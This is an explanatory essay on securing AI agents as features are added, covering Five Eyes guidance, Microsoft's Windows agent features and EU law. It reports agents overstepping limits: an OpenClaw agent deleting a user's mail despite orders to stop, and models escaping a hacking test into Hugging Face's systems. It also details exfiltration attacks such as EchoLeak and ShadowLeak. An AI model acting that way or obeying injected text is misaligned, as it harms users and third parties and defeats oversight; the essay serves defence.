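# Secure by design and security before capability in adding features to AI agents

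## How AI agents gain new features and how those features cause harm

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, choosing its own steps. A chatbot only answers in text, whereas an agent can look through a mailbox, open web pages, change files or make a payment. Developers keep adding abilities like these, and one that helps the user often gives someone else a new way to do damage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

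Two related principles address when a developer should deal with this problem. Secure by design means that the developer treats security as a requirement from the first design decision and takes responsibility for it. Security before capability means that the developer assesses a feature's security and misuse risks, and reduces them to a level it accepts, before releasing the feature to users. The alternative is to release a feature once it works and fix security problems as they are found. To choose between these approaches, a developer needs some idea of how new features cause harm and whether that harm could have been foreseen.

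An email assistant shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose a company releases one that only reads the user's mail and answers questions about it, then expands it in steps that wouldn't surprise a customer. Some months later, the assistant can also search the web and open the pages it finds. Then it can send mail if the user approves each message. Finally, it acts without asking.

### The parts of an agent

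*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrids of traditional software and AI models. The model interprets the request and proposes what to do next, but it only produces text. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, assembles the model's input text, carries out the proposed actions and feeds back the results.

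If the user asks the assistant when her lease ends, the harness gives the model her question, the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox for "lease". The harness runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the model's input. The model then either makes another request or writes its answer. According to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, this loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

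Some tools, such as a mailbox search, fetch information, and others, such as a command that sends a message, change something in the world. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that lasts from one session to the next. The assistant might keep a note that invoices go to the accountant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that once false information gets into memory, the agent can keep acting on it long after the original source is gone.

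An agent's permissions are the tools, data and rights to act that someone has given it. The same mail tool can open one inbox or every inbox in a company, depending on its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as a typical breach of least privilege, the principle that a system should have only the permissions its task needs.

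### Two meanings of "capability"

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) calls access to private data a "capability". He means a permission, which a weak model and a strong one can both have. Other writers use the word for what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. A model often has abilities that it has no permission to use. The model inside the assistant that only reads mail could already write a persuasive letter to the user's bank, but it can't send one. Adding a send tool lets the agent send the letter without changing the model's abilities.

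A developer can also add a feature by switching to a stronger model without changing any tools. An assistant that used to lose track of a task after a few steps can then complete long ones, even though its permissions are the same. A feature can also remove supervision while keeping the same model and tools, as when the assistant stops asking for approval.

The agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. This describes the worst case well. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an attack that does little inside a tightly confined agent but could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Privileges explain less fully how likely the worst case is, because a stronger model can do more with the same permissions for whoever is directing it.

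Kim and colleagues divide an agent's freedom into seven dimensions: the trustworthiness of its outside data, the sensitivity of what it can access, who defines its workflow, the actions open to it, its memory, its tools and its user interface. More freedom on any of them tends to give attackers more ways to attack. The interface is easy to overlook. A display that previews images ranks higher on their scale than one that shows only text, and this difference matters a good deal for the email assistant.

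Users as well as developers can add features to agents. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets users combine tools from different makers. Willison warns that the companies selling the models can't protect users who put together a dangerous combination themselves.

### Prompt injection

Conventional software can keep its instructions apart from the data it works on, but a language model cannot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. They can't do this for a language model, because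 the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model takes the text as an instruction. Willison imagines a message to his own assistant claiming that he wants his password-reset emails forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. Some writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, also apply the term to a user who types the malicious input himself. Willison, who coined the term, calls that jailbreaking and treats it as a separate problem. The distinction is useful because the user is the attacker in jailbreaking but the victim when his assistant reads a malicious email.

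Developers wrap each passage of text in a label that identifies it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and each label is supposed to carry a different degree of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models assign text the role its label indicates. They trained classifiers to identify that role from a model's internal activity, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label.

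The researchers then tried the method on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent with correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. The result depended on how the text sounded rather than how it was labelled. The same confusion predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the confusion was weakest and 70 percent where it was strongest.

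An agent won't necessarily obey a command in a stranger's email. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, plain commands hidden in web pages succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where they reached 26 percent. Willison's 2025 claim that a model had a "very good chance" of obeying such a command now looks too strong. But a disguised version of the same command succeeded between 56 and 70 percent of the time. The researchers' explanation is that current models have memorised familiar attacks but still can't reliably tell where a text comes from. David C suspects that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and tells developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools.

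### Hijacking, misuse and overreach

Outsiders usually use prompt injection to hijack an agent, which means making it act against its own user. The Frontier Model Forum describes a case in which an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that direct the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user did nothing wrong and may never find out that the messages were forwarded.

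Misuse doesn't require tricking the agent, because the agent's own user intends harm. A fraudster could subscribe to the same email assistant, have it research several hundred small firms and their suppliers on the web, and let it send each firm a plausible false invoice. Dehghantanha lists convincing phishing and scam content among the things attackers want from agents. The victim can also be the user's employer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs.

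Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds what its user authorised, without any attacker being involved. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported an example in February 2026. She had run an OpenClaw agent, which operates from the user's own computer, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she gave it access to her real mail, with instructions to ask before acting, it started deleting messages without asking. "I had to RUN to my Mac Mini", she wrote. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. According to Yue's explanation in the database entry, the agent lost the instruction to ask first when it compacted its context, or condensed the running text that the model works from.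 Any limit that exists only as an instruction in that text can be lost in the same way.

A hijacker or a lost instruction can cause an agent to empty a mailbox, but the remedies have little in common. A filter that looks for hidden commands does not stop the fraudster, who gives the agent commands openly, and a rule against writing scam letters would not have protected Yue's mail. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction, separating attacks on agents and accidental harm by them from the risk of criminals using agents to carry out cyberattacks.

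### When the assistant acquires the lethal trifecta

As a rule of thumb, an agent is at risk of being hijacked to steal data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction in, the agent gathers the private data, and the outward channel delivers it. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. A single tool can supply all three, as in Willison's example of a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public posts by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

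The email assistant builds up to it more gradually.

| The assistant can | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The inbox | Mail from anyone | None intended, but the display may load images |
| Also search the web | The inbox | Mail and web pages | The addresses of pages it opens |
| Also send mail | The inbox | Mail and web pages | Page addresses and email |
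| Act without asking | The inbox | Mail and web pages | The same, with no approval |

An assistant that only reads email saves its user a lot of searching. It also lets anyone who knows the user's address put text in front of the model, so it has two parts of the trifecta from the start, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. Even if the assistant can't send data out, an attacker can still distort its answers, for instance by getting it to tell the user that a fake invoice is genuine.

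An AI assistant can leak data even if it cannot send mail on its own. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could read a user's email and files but had no such ability to send. An outsider's email contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something sensitive, the answer included an image whose web address contained the private data. The user's program fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without a click. Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case in which prompt injection led to concrete data theft from a production system. That is debatable, since Willison lists reports of the same kind of exploit going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. The security firm Aim Security built the attack and reported it privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May. Neither knew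 of any use against customers.

Web access lets the assistant check a sender's claims or look up a train. It also gives an attacker a second place to plant instructions and, more importantly, a dependable way to get data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends the site the full address requested, and that sites commonly log those addresses. An attacker can therefore steal a password by getting the assistant to open an address with the password added to the end. The assistant has all three parts of the trifecta once it gains web access, one step before its developer gives it any tool for sending messages.

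*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research when the agent had access to both Gmail and the web. Visually hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. The request went out from the provider's side, so the user's browser and her company's monitoring might not record it. Receiving mail, reading it, opening a public page and writing an answer each look legitimate in isolation. A developer who assessed web access without the inbox would have found very little to steal. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. If information from the conversation is about to reach a third party, the system asks the user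 or blocks the request.

An agent that can send mail saves the user from having to reply herself. It also gives a hijacker an easier way to get data out and the power to act in the user's name, which the trifecta leaves out. For example, the hijacker can send a fraudulent request from her real address to a colleague who trusts her, without stealing any data.

Letting the assistant act without asking saves the user time, even though it adds no new tools or data. One consultant told Goldman that his agent had arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it and reported when the job was done. But this autonomy also helps attackers by removing the one person who might have noticed a strange message before it went out, although the Frontier Model Forum cautions that some users click through approval requests without reading them. Ordinary errors also accumulate.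 Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95 percent accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing all twenty without a mistake is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent.

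## What secure by design, secure by default and security before capability each require

Secure by design is about how a developer builds a product. Secure by default is about the state the product is in when the user receives it, and security before capability is about the order in which the developer does the work. People use the terms loosely, partly because a careful company would follow all three at once. But a company can follow one and neglect the others, for example when it is about to add a send tool to an email assistant.

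Under secure by design, the developer works out who could abuse the send tool before building it, and takes responsibility for preventing that abuse rather than leaving it to the customer. It might decide that the assistant can reply only to people already in a conversation, and enforce this with ordinary software, whatever the model outputs. Under secure by default, the assistant ships with sending switched off or with approval required for every message, and the user has to change a setting to allow anything riskier. Under security before capability, the developer doesn't release the tool outside the company until it has tested whether a malicious email can take control of it and whether a fraudster could use it to send scams, and has reduced both risks to a level it accepts.

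A well-built send tool is still not secure by default if the developer ships it switched on for every customer. A tool that is off by default may be badly built, and the user learns this only after switching it on. Keeping a tool off by default protects only the people who leave it off, and developers add features because they expect people to use them.

### Windows 11's agent features

In October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for Windows, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's own apps and files to do tasks such as sorting documents or sending email. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the protections the company had added to the operating system. The agent works under its own Windows account, so the system can apply different rules to it and distinguish its actions from the user's. It also has a separate workspace with its own desktop,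 which limits how much of the user's activity it can see. Agents that integrate with Windows must carry a signature from a trusted source, which makes it possible to block one that turns out to be malicious.

Microsoft shipped the feature switched off, with a warning about prompt injection, which it calls cross-prompt injection. According to the setting's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), such an attack could lead the agent to leak data or install malware.

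So the feature meets secure by default. Only an administrator can turn the setting on, but this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer, whether or not they chose it. With the setting on, an agent could get read and write access to six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and an owner could withhold them only by switching off the whole feature. In a later preview build, Microsoft made Windows ask for consent for each agent, with options to always allow access, ask every time or never allow it.

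It is harder to argue that Microsoft put security before capability. Microsoft began giving Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows, on 17 November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025). A month earlier, it had promised to add finer security and privacy controls during the preview, before making the feature broadly available. The volunteers therefore had the agent before they had all the controls. One of Microsoft's stated goals is also for users to approve every action an agent takes, but its announcement said only that Copilot Actions "may request" extra approval for sensitive steps.

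OODA Loop's *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines* reports that critics asked why large technology companies push out new features before anyone can fully understand and contain their dangerous behaviour. Microsoft answered that it had limited access to gather feedback and strengthen security. Whether it broke the rule of security before capability depends on whether a preview counts as a release. Insiders volunteer to run unfinished software, but their files are real, and a malicious document is as effective against them as against anyone else. The fairest reading is probably that Microsoft applied the rule to the general public and relaxed it for volunteers.

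The general public was still waiting for the setting in June 2026, when Microsoft's support page described it as a preview. Related features moved forward, again as opt-in features. In April, Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) reported that Microsoft had brought agents on the taskbar to the last testing stage before public release and would not turn them on automatically. In October, Microsoft still wrote in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* that Copilot "will be able to" act on a user's behalf with the user's permission.

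In June 2026 Microsoft previewed Execution Containers, which confine AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. Light containers restrict a single process, such as code that the model has just written. Heavier ones give the agent its own session and account, with a clipboard and desktop separate from the user's. Microsoft made the containers generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Execution Containers GA*, 2026).

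*Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read the live server's settings to determine how the site runs, but it should not change them. Without a container, it might change them to finish sooner and break the site in the process. Windows is meant to block such a change inside a container even if the agent attempts it, because the agent cannot edit its own limits.

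A well-designed container can still ship with its limits unenforced, or arrive after the agent it is meant to contain. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a permissive mode that lets forbidden operations through and records them, so that the developer can see what the agent needs before tightening the rules. A developer who shipped a product in that mode would have built the limits without giving users their protection. The finished containers arrived almost eleven months after the first Insiders received Copilot Actions, although those Insiders had the simpler workspace from the start.

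### Three strengths of security before capability

Some disagreement about cases like this one comes from people holding different versions of the same rule. The weakest version requires only that a developer assess a feature before releasing it. The developer must look for problems but is free to decide what to do about them. It could find that malicious emails hijack the send tool in a third of attempts, publish that figure in the documentation and release the tool unchanged.

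In a stronger version, the developer sets a safety threshold before seeing any test results and releases the feature only if it meets that threshold, for example by resisting a given set of attacks in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. A company that has spent months on a feature will find reasons to accept whatever results it gets, so a threshold it picks afterwards constrains it very little. General definitions of security before capability call for reducing risk "to an accepted level", which is a threshold only if somebody writes the level down beforehand.

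Under the strongest version, developers don't start building a feature until they have a design that keeps the worst outcome tolerable even if an attacker controls the model completely. For email, an assistant that can reply only to people already in a conversation comes close to meeting this requirement. A hijacker could still make it send those people private information or something embarrassing or dishonest, but couldn't make it write to an outside address. David C's advice to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools leads toward this approach.

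Each version has drawbacks, and stronger versions have larger ones. Assessment takes time. A threshold may hold back a feature that would have harmed almost nobody, and it is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A bounded design's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on measuring the model's resistance to attacks, but it rules out some features people want, such as an assistant that can write to anyone about anything.

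Microsoft clearly met the weakest version with Copilot Actions, since it publicly described the main attack before the first volunteers received the agent. It didn't say in its announcement or on the support page how safe the feature had to be. The design only partly limited the harm. The agent couldn't take over the user's whole account, but the six folders it could access hold most of what many people keep on a computer.

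### From Saltzer and Schroeder to the principles for agents

Most of these ideas are far older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing systems that control who can see and change information. They include least privilege and fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it.

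Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing access by default because designers make mistakes. If the designer forgets to grant a permission, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and the mistake soon comes to light. If the designer instead lists what is forbidden and leaves something out, the system lets an intruder in and possibly nobody notices. Similarly, for an agent with web access, an omission from a list of permitted sites might block a train timetable, while an omission from a list of forbidden sites could let a password out. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about how to build systems, not when to release them, so none of the three strengths is theirs, but a developer looking for a design that limits harm would still start with their principles.

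In January 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through Microsoft's software the year before, Bill Gates sent employees a memo titled *Trustworthy Computing*. He told them to choose security whenever they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because it only sets a priority for engineers who already know of a problem. It doesn't require them to look for problems, and it doesn't specify how much security is enough.

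Under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of procedures that became mandatory inside the company in 2004, a team sets a security threshold called a "bug bar" early in a project and is not supposed to lower it later. For instance, the team may decide that the product will ship with no known vulnerability rated critical or important. This kind of threshold doesn't fit agents well, because a team can't count and repair an agent's weakness to prompt injection as it can known flaws.

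Two decades after the Gates memo, governments took up the part of the idea that concerns responsibility. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the founding document of CISA's Secure by Design campaign. It argued that technology makers had left too much of the burden of security to customers, and asked makers to take responsibility for what happens to their customers. To make safe defaults the norm, it suggested that makers publish loosening guides instead of the hardening guides they had long published. A hardening guide tells customers how to make a product safe, while a loosening guide starts from a safe product and explains the risks of relaxing its protections. The document also asked makers to assess likely threats and design protections against them. This combines a strong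 version of secure by design with the weakest version of security before capability.

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA applied the approach to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. Under the guidelines, developers should release an AI system only after a security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and should tell users about its known limitations. These guidelines also call for an assessment without setting a result that the system must achieve. Their advice to restrict which actions an AI system can trigger comes closer to a bounded design.

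Microsoft had to return to the subject in 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that a series of avoidable errors at the company had let hackers linked to China read American officials' email in 2023. The panel suggested that Microsoft consider setting aside feature work in its cloud products until it had made substantial security improvements. In May the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if new features had to wait. Like Gates, Nadella stated a priority. The panel had gone further by suggesting a condition for resuming feature work, though it didn't define how much improvement would be enough. Stating a priority also doesn't ensure that a company follows it. Less than three weeks after the memo, Microsoft unveiled Windows Recall, a feature that stored regular images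 of the user's screen, then delayed it after security researchers objected.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group that develops open security standards, published three principles for agents in July 2025. People should govern an agent and remain accountable for it. The agent should have strict limits on what it can do and a planned way of failing, such as halting or falling back to a few predictable functions. It should also produce records detailed enough for people to verify what it did.

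The coalition mainly emphasizes limits, because nobody can predict the exact path an agent will take. It wants permissions specific to each purpose, covering data, tools and even computing power, and a list of actions that are always prohibited. These limits amount to a bounded design, but the coalition doesn't tell developers to wait until one is in place. Its only clear rule about order is that model makers, agent developers and customers should divide accountability among themselves before anyone chooses a model or starts building. Gates and Nadella assumed that security and features sometimes conflict. The coalition denies that the future of AI security lies in choosing between innovation and protection, which leaves developers without guidance when they do have to choose.

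The coalition is also wary of asking people to approve everything an agent does, because approvals slow the agent down and tired users click through them. It would have people intervene directly only when events are risky or unusual.

### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

Government agencies have since been more cautious than the coalition. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners from across the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance is for organisations that adopt agents and developers who make them. The agencies sort the risks into five groups.

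| Risk group | What goes wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Weak choices at set-up leave openings for later | A support agent keeps relying on a permission check from start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way that nobody intended, or misleads people | An agent that has to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
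| Structure | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents accept one another's false outputs, and one of them picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an outcome | Several agents process a payment wrongly, and their logs are in fragments |

The agencies' main scenario for privilege risk, which is hypothetical, shows how the groups overlap. An organisation has an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only at the initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering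 an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

In this pattern, which security specialists call a confused deputy, someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for him. The scenario counts against the weakest version of security before capability, because the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions before using it and so could claim to have assessed the risk. But it judged the permissions badly, and it didn't review them again when other agents began to depend on the procurement agent. An assessment covers the system as it was at the time, and each later addition changes what the earlier ones can do.

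The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment. An organisation should start an agent with little access and independence, perhaps in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and extend both in steps. The organisation should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to remove access after a failure. Developers should study the threats and design protections before they build anything. A person should have to approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that decided this would be enforcing its own limits.

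This combines elements of all three strengths. The advice to developers leans towards a bounded design, and the phased deployment works like a series of thresholds, although the agencies never say what result an evaluation should show before an organisation takes the next step. They have a reason for being vague, since they concede elsewhere in the guidance that current tests for agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly capture real conditions, so that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". Organisations are therefore supposed to expand an agent's powers based on evaluations that the agencies themselves have little trust in. Until the tests improve, it is safer to rely more on limits that hold even when the tests miss something, and the agencies do tell organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

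Their use of "secure by default" differs a little from CISA's because it concerns how an agent behaves when something goes wrong, rather than the settings a customer starts with. They recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, and that it keep some of its functions when others fail. This is still close to Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted systems to respond to mistakes by refusing access.

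The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but the conclusion of their guidance suggests that organisations can begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand from there. Taken literally, the advice would rule out an email assistant for most offices, since few inboxes contain nothing sensitive. It would also make parts of the guidance pointless, such as the recommendation that high-stakes actions need the agreement of several agents as well as a person. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or could be dropped.

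The softer reading gained support in July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement about an incident involving OpenAI's models. During a test of their hacking ability, the models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that restrict such activity in its products. The directorate still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It repeated the advice on least privilege, human approval and isolation, calling this a secure-by-design approach.

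The incident shows a problem with any rule that relies on testing before release, because the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. A developer that contains a powerful agent only after the assessment has acted too late, which is some support for putting the limits in place first.

### Which duties are binding

None of the documents above has the force of law. The strongest legal version of these principles is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, which include devices and most software that people install. Before selling such a product in the EU, the maker must assess its cybersecurity risks and take account of them from planning to maintenance. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it must come with a secure default configuration unless it is tailored to a business customer by agreement. These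 duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents started earlier, on 11 September 2026.

The act therefore makes secure by design and secure by default compulsory, and it sets a threshold for release by banning known exploitable vulnerabilities. A new feature or other change made after sale counts as a substantial modification if it alters the product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements, and the maker then has to show compliance again. Giving an email assistant the power to send mail could well qualify. The main duties don't apply to products already on the market before December 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them after that date.

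It is unclear how the threshold applies to agents. If an agent's weakness to prompt injection counted as a known exploitable vulnerability in itself, hardly any agent that reads outside text could legally be sold. Since the act ties its requirements to the maker's risk assessment, regulators will more likely ask whether the maker limited what an attacker could do with the weakness. The act covers remote services that a product needs to work, but it may not cover a service that customers use entirely through a website.

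Article 15 of the EU's AI Act separately requires a narrower group of systems, those classed as high-risk, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as screening job applicants, so it would include an agent that ranks applications but not an ordinary email assistant. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 also sets a threshold, since the provider has to show compliance before putting the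 system on the market, but "appropriate" will remain vague until technical standards define it.

The United States has relied on voluntary measures. CISA followed its 2023 guidance with a Secure by Design pledge in May 2024, in which software companies promised to work towards goals such as fewer default passwords, with no penalty for missing them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies, published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents that work together. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in January 2026 how developers should secure agents, and NIST announced an initiative on agent standards the following month. Developers can ignore all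 of this without breaking federal law, though customers may come to require it in contracts.

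## The argument for assessing security before adding a feature

A developer who puts security before capability pays for tests, and accepts delay, to prevent harm that might never have happened. The argument that this is worthwhile has five premises:

1. New permissions raise the worst harm an agent can do, and they combine with the permissions it already has.
2. Some of that harm is irreversible, or falls on people who never chose the feature.
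3. Flaws are harder to remove after release.
4. An assessment finds enough of them to matter.
5. Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids.

All five can be true of one feature and mostly false of another. For example, tools for sending email and checking the time both give the assistant a new permission, but only the email tool is much use to someone who hijacks the assistant.

### Permissions and the worst case

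According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security firm Forcepoint consider an agent low risk if it can only summarise web pages, but a valuable target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

Combinations of permissions are easier to overlook. An agent with five permissions has ten possible groups of three, and a sixth permission doubles that to twenty. Most are harmless, but the lethal trifecta is a group of three, and a developer who tests the new tool on its own won't find it. Assessments take more work as an agent gains tools, because the developer has to check each new tool alongside all the old ones.

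A severe worst case isn't enough reason to refuse a permission, though, because the likelihood of the harm matters too. A hijacker with access to a hospital's calendar could cancel operations, but a developer who refused every permission with a frightening worst case would add hardly any. Some new tools also reduce the danger. If a developer replaces an agent's general access to the command line with a tool that does one job, a hijacker can do less. The premise holds only for permissions that extend what an agent can reach, and even then it's a reason to assess the feature, which may turn out to be fine.

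### Harm that nobody can undo

A user can restore deleted mail from a backup, but she can't undo the leak of a client's medical details to a stranger's server. The leak also harms the client, who had no say in giving an agent access to the inbox. Neither did the other people whose messages are in it, or a colleague who pays a false invoice sent from the user's real address.

Sceptics can reply that this harm is mostly hypothetical, since researchers carried out most of the known attacks, including EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, to show that they were possible. If real attackers aren't interested, delaying a feature to keep them out wastes time.

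In April 2026, Google published a study of how real attackers were using prompt injection on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

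Many of the real injections were harmless. Some site owners hid joke instructions for AI assistants or asked them to add context to summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or leave their site. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading. A small number aimed to steal data, and several told the agent to delete all files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

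Forcepoint published slightly more worrying findings the same week. According to Help Net Security, one page contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Another tried to steer agents towards a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

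So the sceptics are largely right about how common serious attacks were on the public web in early 2026. Google did find 32 percent more malicious injections in February than in November, but it didn't publish the underlying page counts, which could be small. It also counted planted text rather than victims, so its study doesn't measure how often anyone lost data or money.

The study is much weaker evidence about email. Google searched for known phrases on public pages and left out most social media. A criminal who wants one company's contracts can send instructions straight to an employee's inbox, where no web archive would record them, so he has no reason to post them on a public page.

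A lack of attacks is also a poor reason to give agents more power. Google suggests that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that in the past, even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. If that's correct, agents were fairly safe partly because they couldn't reliably do what attackers wanted. A developer who adds a payment tool and a stronger model removes that protection.

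### The cost of late repairs

The usual argument for finding flaws early is that fixing them late costs far more. Software engineers have repeated this since the 1970s, generally relying on Barry Boehm's work. In one widely copied chart adapted from his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, the effort needed to correct an error in a product's requirements rises 40-fold by the time users are testing it. Another chart shows a 100-fold rise before delivery for larger projects.

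In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found surprisingly little evidence that delay makes issues harder to resolve. Nearly every citation for the claim led back to Boehm's book or related work. They identified nine sources with data from real projects, but often could not obtain the original figures. One NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

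The researchers then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects had logged their working time and the stages at which each error arose and was fixed. Errors that arose before development began took a median of 10 minutes to resolve during design inspection and 11 minutes during system testing. Requirements errors took 13 minutes at the first review and 33 during integration testing, when the team combined its code with other people's, but the times varied so much that this increase could have been due to chance. The only statistically significant rise was for planning errors, which took three times as long to resolve when developers caught them while testing individual units of code.

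This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't settle what happens after release, because the data stop before the software reached its users. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older papers also reported steep increases before delivery, which should have shown up in the data. That is a fair point against Boehm's curve, but it doesn't show what it costs to fix a flaw in a product with a million users. One of the older reports, from the telecoms company Nortel in 1995, compared repairs in the field with repairs during system testing and found an exponential increase.

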